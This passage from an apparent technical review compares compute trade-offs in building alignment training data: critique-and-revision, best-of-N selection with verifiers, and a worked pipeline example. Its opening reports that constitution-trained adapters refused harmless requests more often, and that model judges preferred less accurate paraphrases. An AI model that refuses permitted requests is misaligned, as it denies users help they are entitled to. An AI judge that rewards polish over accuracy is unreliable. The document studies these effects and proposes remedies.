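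Training can extend this caution to new requests, which may be why Lowet and Kurzeja's constitution adapters refused harmless requests more often. The obvious remedies are to let the critic approve a draft unchanged and to score helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

Revision can also make text more uniform. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase 100 translations produced by a separate system. The paraphrases were less accurate, but the models judged them to be better. Over repeated rounds of self-refinement, fluency and clarity rose steadily on an automatic measure while accuracy stayed flat. A developer who skimmed the results would see smoother prose and might conclude that the data had improved.

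The evidence that revision reduces variety is less direct. Xu and colleagues suggest that it does because models favour text in their own style, but they did not measure the effect. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others in which model-written code varied less than the code in the training data, especially after the models were trained on human preferences. That study covers model output in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of revision.

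Li, Sun and Deng's analysis suggests one reason to expect a loss of variety. If a prompt has M equally good answers, fine-tuning on one of them also teaches the model which of the M to give, which takes log₂ M bits. With 1,024 good answers, the model learns 10 bits about a choice that doesn't matter. A verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" carries at most one bit and doesn't specify which good answer to give, though reinforcement learning on such verdicts can still lead the model to give only one. A developer who fine-tunes on revisions can keep several different ones for each prompt, so that the model doesn't learn that only one wording is right.

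## How should compute be divided between drafting, checking and rewriting?

Keeping several revisions of each response takes compute that a developer with a fixed budget could instead use for more prompts, more drafts per prompt, more or better checks, more rounds of rewriting, or a larger model at one of these stages. The studies of alignment data described so far rarely compare these options using equal amounts of compute. For example, adding the response rewrite to Kutasov and colleagues' pipeline lowered misbehaviour from 19% to about 1%, but it also added compute.

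### Counting the calls

The number of model calls gives a first approximation to the cost. These are the calls needed for one prompt:

| Procedure | Calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N drafts, each scored once | 2N | 32 for 16 drafts |
| N drafts, each scored V times | N(1 + V) | 80 for 16 drafts and 4 scores |
| N drafts in a knockout tournament | N + (N − 1) | 31 for 16 drafts |
| N drafts, every pair compared | N + N(N − 1)/2 | 136 for 16 drafts |
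| One draft, R rounds of critique and revision | 1 + 2R | 9 for 4 rounds |
| N drafts, R rounds each | N(1 + 2R) | 144 for 16 drafts and 4 rounds |

Ranking N drafts by comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, so the compute needed for judging grows roughly with the square of the number of drafts. Sixteen drafts need 120 comparisons, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to offset a preference for the draft shown first. A knockout tournament needs only 15, but one wrong judgment can eliminate the best draft.

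Calls also differ in cost. A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations per token, so a judge with 70 billion parameters costs nearly nine times as much per token as one with 8 billion. Length matters too. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, write the cost of S solutions with V checks each as

cost = S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. They set λ to 2 for their trained verifiers, so one solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 solutions. The formula leaves out the cost of reading, which matters for revision because the model has to read the earlier draft in every round.

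### What is a better check worth?

Let σ be the standard deviation of true quality among the drafts for a prompt, and let ρ be the correlation between true quality and the verifier's scores. If quality and scores are jointly normal (roughly, both follow bell curves and are related by a straight line plus noise), best-of-N raises expected quality by

gain = ρσE[max_N]

Here E[max_N] is the expected value of the largest of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for N = 2, 1.03 for N = 4, 1.42 for N = 8, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.07 for N = 32.

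Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this in a few lines. They measure quality G and score P in standard deviations from their averages. Joint normality means G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²)Z, where Z is noise independent of the scores. Picking the draft with the highest P leaves the average of Z at zero, so the expected quality of the chosen draft is ρ times the expected highest score.

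By this formula, sixteen drafts and a weak verifier with ρ = 0.5 gain about 0.88σ, while four drafts and a strong verifier with ρ = 0.9 gain about 0.93σ. Suppose a draft takes 1 unit of compute and a weak check takes 0.1. Sixteen drafts and their checks then take 17.6 units. Split across four drafts, the same compute allows 4.4 units each, 1 for drafting and 3.4 for the strong check. The strong check can therefore use 34 times as much compute as the weak one and still give a slightly larger gain for the same total.

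This happens because E[max_N] grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N) for large N. A verifier with ρ = 0.5 needs about 31 drafts to match a perfect verifier choosing among four.

Repeating a weak check can also help, but only if its errors vary. If two checks of the same draft have correlation r with each other, the average of V checks has a correlation with true quality of

ρ_V = ρ√(V / (1 + (V − 1)r))

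With ρ = 0.5 and errors that are independent between checks, r is 0.25 and four checks raise the correlation to 0.76. The budget of 17.6 units covers twelve drafts with four checks each, and the gain rises to 1.23σ. If the judge's errors mostly repeat, so that r is 0.8, four checks raise the correlation only to 0.54 and the gain is 0.88σ, the same as with sixteen drafts checked once each. Correlated errors between different judges limit a panel in the same way.

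The formula is less reliable when quality and scores aren't normally distributed. Reddy M and Karmakar tested it on short computer programs, whose quality they could measure by running them. A simple verifier with ρ of about 0.5 chose among 4,096 programs, and its choices were on average only 32% as good as a perfect verifier's. Language-model judges that read Python code without running it had a correlation of only about 0.12, yet from 32 candidates they chose programs 74% as good as the best available. The 74% overstates the judges' skill, because it includes quality that a randomly chosen program would also have had. Even so, the ordinary correlation predicted the results poorly in both cases. Predictions based on how the language-model judges ranked the programs had a median error of about 4%.

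Better judges made better use of extra drafts in all these tests. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices were 84% as good as a perfect verifier's when it had two drafts to choose from, and 73% as good when it had 32. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, fell from 86% to 82%, which could be due to chance.

### Where selection runs out

Real drafts may all have the same fault. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, and so implies that enough drafts will always include an excellent one. If 1% of drafts are good, the chance that sixteen drafts include a good one is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. In the other 85% of cases, even a perfect verifier has no good draft to select. It takes 69 drafts to reach a 50% chance of including a good one, and 299 to reach 95%.

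*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) cites several studies in which sampling soon solved the easy problems, but each further problem often took exponentially more compute. One reason is that new drafts tend to resemble old ones. Bilal and colleagues grouped a model's solutions to competition problems by how similar their wording was. On average, two solutions to the same problem fell into about 1.2 groups, and 32 solutions fell into only about 2.5.

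Rewriting can produce responses that sampling rarely does. Suppose revision repairs 30% of bad drafts and spoils 10% of good ones. If 1% of drafts are good, a draft, a critique and a revision take three calls and give a good response about 31% of the time. Using the three calls for separate drafts gives at least one good response only 3% of the time. At these rates, revision is more likely to give a good response until about 15% of drafts are good, even if a perfect verifier picks from the three drafts and uses no compute.

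This depends on the repair rate staying at 30% for prompts that the generator nearly always fails. That is plausible when the fault is an omission, but not when the model lacks the knowledge to correct it.

### Revising or drafting again

In an early comparison, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) gave a Google PaLM 2 model the same number of attempts at competition mathematics problems, either as independent solutions or as successive revisions. Prompting alone did not produce useful revisions, so they first fine-tuned the model on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. The trained model still turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, so they used a verifier or a vote to choose the final answer from the whole sequence.

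With that safeguard, revising did slightly better than starting afresh. Using all the compute for revisions worked best on easy problems, while hard ones often needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. By choosing the best mixture for each level of difficulty, Snell and colleagues could beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 answers instead of 256. That comparison leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty, for which they drew 2,048 answers to each problem.

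The advantage on easy problems is compatible with the break-even condition, under which revision helps most when drafts are poor, because that condition holds the repair rate fixed. The repair rate may be lower on hard problems, since the first attempt may take the wrong approach altogether and small corrections will then rarely lead to the right answer.

*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) reports the opposite result for two later reasoning models, QwQ and R1-Distill-32b. For the same number of generated tokens, extra independent solutions raised the chance of at least one right answer much more than extra revisions did. The researchers prompted these models to revise, without the special training Snell and colleagues used.

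The wording of the request may explain some of the disagreement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, had Qwen3-4B solve each problem eleven times in a row, with its latest solution in view each time. The prompt called this "a previous attempt", didn't indicate whether it was right, and told the model to solve the problem independently. There was no critique. Accuracy on two recent mathematics contests rose from 53.8% on the first attempt to 63.6% on the last. The researchers also tried other prompts, and measured how often each step fixed a wrong answer or broke a right one:

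| What the model saw | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its previous solution, presented neutrally | 3.8% | 2.0% | 63.6% |
| The same, with an instruction to check and correct it | 2.1% | 1.2% | 60.4% |
| Only its previous final answer | 7.0% | 4.0% | 59.3% |
| A solution to a different problem | 14.4% | 13.8% | 50.6% |

The full solution seems to have helped the model keep what was right. Without the reasoning, the model changed its answers more often, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

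With this method, the model's fifth attempt was more accurate than a majority vote over ten independent solutions, and the model had written 68.6% fewer tokens. Halving the number of attempts would save only about 50% of the tokens, so the later attempts must have been shorter, presumably because the model reused earlier steps. When the two methods used about the same number of tokens, revision was 2.13 points more accurate. That margin is small, and the token counts leave out the solutions the model had to read.

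The refinements were also useful as training data. After Wu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on guidance from its own successive solutions, its first attempts averaged 42.0% across five contests. Before this training, the model reached only 39.7% after ten refinements. A developer who trains on revisions spends compute on revising once, instead of every time the model answers a user.

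Bilal and colleagues' results suggest that extra rounds soon stop helping. Their method uses one call to draft each solution and three more per solution in each round, so eight solutions with four rounds take 104 calls, compared with eight for a simple vote. On one set of problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 32.5% with the 104-call setting, but it scored the same with five solutions and four rounds (65 calls) and with ten solutions and two rounds (70 calls). Adding a fifth round with eight solutions lowered the score to 27.5%, though the set apparently has about 40 problems, so this is a difference of only two problems.

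The stronger models in the same study also gained less per unit of compute. Refinement improved Qwen2.5-1.5B by about 17 percentage points over voting for every quadrillion extra operations. The figure was 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, partly because larger models take more compute to run.

### Drafting more or checking more

Singhi and colleagues compared two ways of using a compute budget on mathematics problems. A model could write many solutions and vote, taking the most common answer, or write fewer solutions and check each one up to 32 times, with written reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, checking needed eight times as much compute as voting to do equally well, and 128 times as much to do 3.8% better. The pattern was similar for larger models, a reasoning model and science questions, although the amount of extra compute varied.

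Improving the verifier was a much more efficient use of compute than repeating its checks. A verifier fine-tuned on critiques from GPT-4o matched one that was only prompted, while using as little as one sixteenth of the compute. Checking helped most on the hardest problems, where the most common answer is more often wrong.

For developers who do spend compute on checks, Singhi and colleagues estimated how best to divide it between writing solutions and checking them. As the compute budget C grows, the best number of solutions grows in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks per solution.

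Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested a panel of different verifiers instead of repeated checks by one. Their system, Weaver, combines 33 open judges and reward models (models trained to score responses) and gives more weight to the accurate ones. It estimates their accuracy mainly from how often they agree with one another, and uses known correct answers for only 1% of the questions. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question. Across four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, a majority vote among the answers was right 72.2% of the time and Weaver's choice 87.7%. The weighting mattered a great deal, since an unweighted average of ten leading reward models was right only 69.1% of the time.

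Weaver's estimates assume that verifiers make independent errors once the true answer is fixed, which is doubtful because models often make the same mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added verifier helped less than the last, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

Running Weaver's whole panel takes far more compute than writing the answers. A 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept about 98% of its accuracy on one of the question sets and added less than 1% to the compute used for drafting. A developer can likewise run compute-heavy checks on a sample, then filter the rest with a small model trained on the results. But the small model may learn superficial signs of quality, such as length, and it can't correct errors that the whole panel makes.

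### Cheaper drafts and more prompts

A developer can also get more drafts from the same compute by using a smaller model. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared training data from Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The smaller model could write three solutions per problem with the compute the larger one needed to write one. At that budget, the smaller model solved 11% more of the competition problems and produced 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. However, in a human check, the share of solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning was about seven percentage points higher for the smaller model.

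Models fine-tuned on the cheaper data nevertheless did better. Even the 27-billion-parameter model learned more from the smaller model's solutions than from its own.

Bansal and colleagues filtered the solutions by comparing final answers with an answer key, which takes almost no compute. Without a key, the compute needed for checking reduces the small model's advantage. Suppose a small model uses 1 unit of compute per draft, a large model uses 3, and a good judge uses 3 to check a draft from either. With the same compute, the small model then produces 1.5 checked drafts for every one from the large model, instead of the three it would produce if checking took no compute.

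Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, asked whether to collect more questions or more answers to the same questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered about 1,800 mathematics and 2,000 physics questions, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on up to 32 correct answers per question. More answers kept helping, but by less each time. Accuracy after r answers per question closely followed

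P(r) ≈ P∞ − A / r^α

where P∞ is the most that these questions and this teacher can achieve, and A and α are positive constants fitted to the data. Curves fitted to runs with up to 16 answers per question predicted the result for 32 to within about half a percentage point on average.

Guo and colleagues then held the number of training examples constant. At small budgets, a quarter of the questions with four times as many answers each did about as well as the full set. At larger budgets, using more questions worked better, but only if the questions were new. Variations that the teacher model wrote from existing questions did worse than extra answers to the originals.

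Guo and colleagues found that correcting wrong solutions was no better than sampling more right ones. This differs from Kutasov and colleagues' result, probably because DeepSeek-V3.1 often solved these problems correctly, so sampling alone could produce good solutions. Guo and colleagues also matched the number of examples, not the compute, so correcting solutions could still take less compute than sampling where right ones are rare.

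New prompts are most useful where the model being trained is weak. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) repeatedly picked the questions on which a small model was least sure of its answer, and had a stronger model write new questions like them. This gave better results than generating all the data in advance on the same budget. The uncertainty score took little compute to calculate and worked at least as well as asking the stronger model to grade the answers. However, it would miss prompts on which a model is confidently wrong, which are probably common among questions of conduct.

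### What must hold for alignment data

Nearly all these results come from problems with known answers. The best-of-N formula applies to ethical advice only if the judge ranks a generator's drafts in roughly the order that careful people would, so a developer has to measure ρ against human labels, not another model's verdicts. Majority voting was the best use of a small budget in Singhi and colleagues' experiments, but it isn't available for advice.

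Most of these studies try to find one right answer to each question, while a training set also needs varied responses and difficult prompts.

Compute may also matter less when the data set is small. Kutasov and colleagues' advice data contained three million tokens. A pipeline that wrote 100 tokens for every one it kept would generate 300 million in total, far fewer than the two billion or so that Guo and colleagues' academic study used. A large developer can therefore run many checks and revisions on such data, and reliable human labels are probably the scarcer resource.

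### Choosing a pipeline

A developer can replace many of these assumptions with measurements on a small sample. Suppose the aim is to produce advice like the response to the power-grid architect. The developer chooses 100 prompts, 50 routine and 50 hard, and generates four drafts for each. A model then criticises and revises all 400 drafts. People label the 800 texts as good or bad without knowing which are revisions, and the judge separately labels the drafts.

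Suppose 140 of the 200 drafts for routine prompts are labeled good, but only 20 of the 200 for hard prompts. The judge passes 128 of the 160 good drafts (80%) and 48 of the 240 bad ones (20%). Revision repairs 96 of the bad drafts (40%) and spoils 16 of the good ones (10%), so it would repair as many drafts as it spoils if 80% of drafts were good. To keep the example simple, assume these rates are the same for both kinds of prompt.

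If a draft costs 1 unit, a check 0.5, and a critique with its revision 2, then 3 units buy either two checked drafts or one revised draft. With two drafts, the developer keeps one that passes, choosing at random if both or neither do. These are the shares of good responses to expect:

| Prompts | Single draft (1 unit) | Best of two (3 units) | One revision (3 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 83% | 75% |
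| Hard | 10% | 15% | 45% |
| Average | 40% | 49% | 60% |

Revision is better on average, but the best plan is to select on routine prompts and revise on hard ones, which gives 64%. This needs no extra compute if the developer can tell from the topic which prompts are hard.

The sample contains only 20 good drafts for hard prompts, so the estimate of how often revision spoils them is weak. If revision spoiled two of the 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The developer should label more of these drafts before relying on the estimate.

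If the judge is the weak point, labels can improve it. Reddy M and Karmakar found that showing a judge a record of its past errors made it worse, while training a small model to adjust the judge's scores reduced the error in those scores by 59%. In their simplest test, 150 labels on candidates that the verifier had chosen were more useful than 1,500 on random ones. This advantage disappeared on real code with a very weak verifier. The developer still needs the random sample to estimate the pass rates.

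The next step is to train small models on data sets of equal cost. With 9,000 units each, the developer could compare:

- 9,000 single drafts, each to a different prompt
- 3,000 responses chosen from two drafts
- 3,000 revised responses
- 3,000 responses from the split plan
- 3,000 single drafts whose prompt includes the reviser's instructions, with enough room for reasoning to bring the cost to 3 units each

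The last set tests whether the revision step is needed. Training three times on each set, for 15 runs in total, gives some idea of how much the results vary by chance. The tests should include situations unlike the training prompts, and harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. People, or a judge that wasn't used to make the data, should score the responses.

Repeating the comparison with 3,000 units per data set is worthwhile because the options Guo and colleagues compared performed about equally at small budgets and diverged at larger ones. The trend between two sizes is therefore a better guide to the full run than either result alone.

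Before scaling up, the developer should measure draft quality again, using drafts from the generator that will write the final data. If a larger model writes good drafts 85% of the time and the reviser's rates stay the same, revising every draft would lower the share of good responses to 82.5%.
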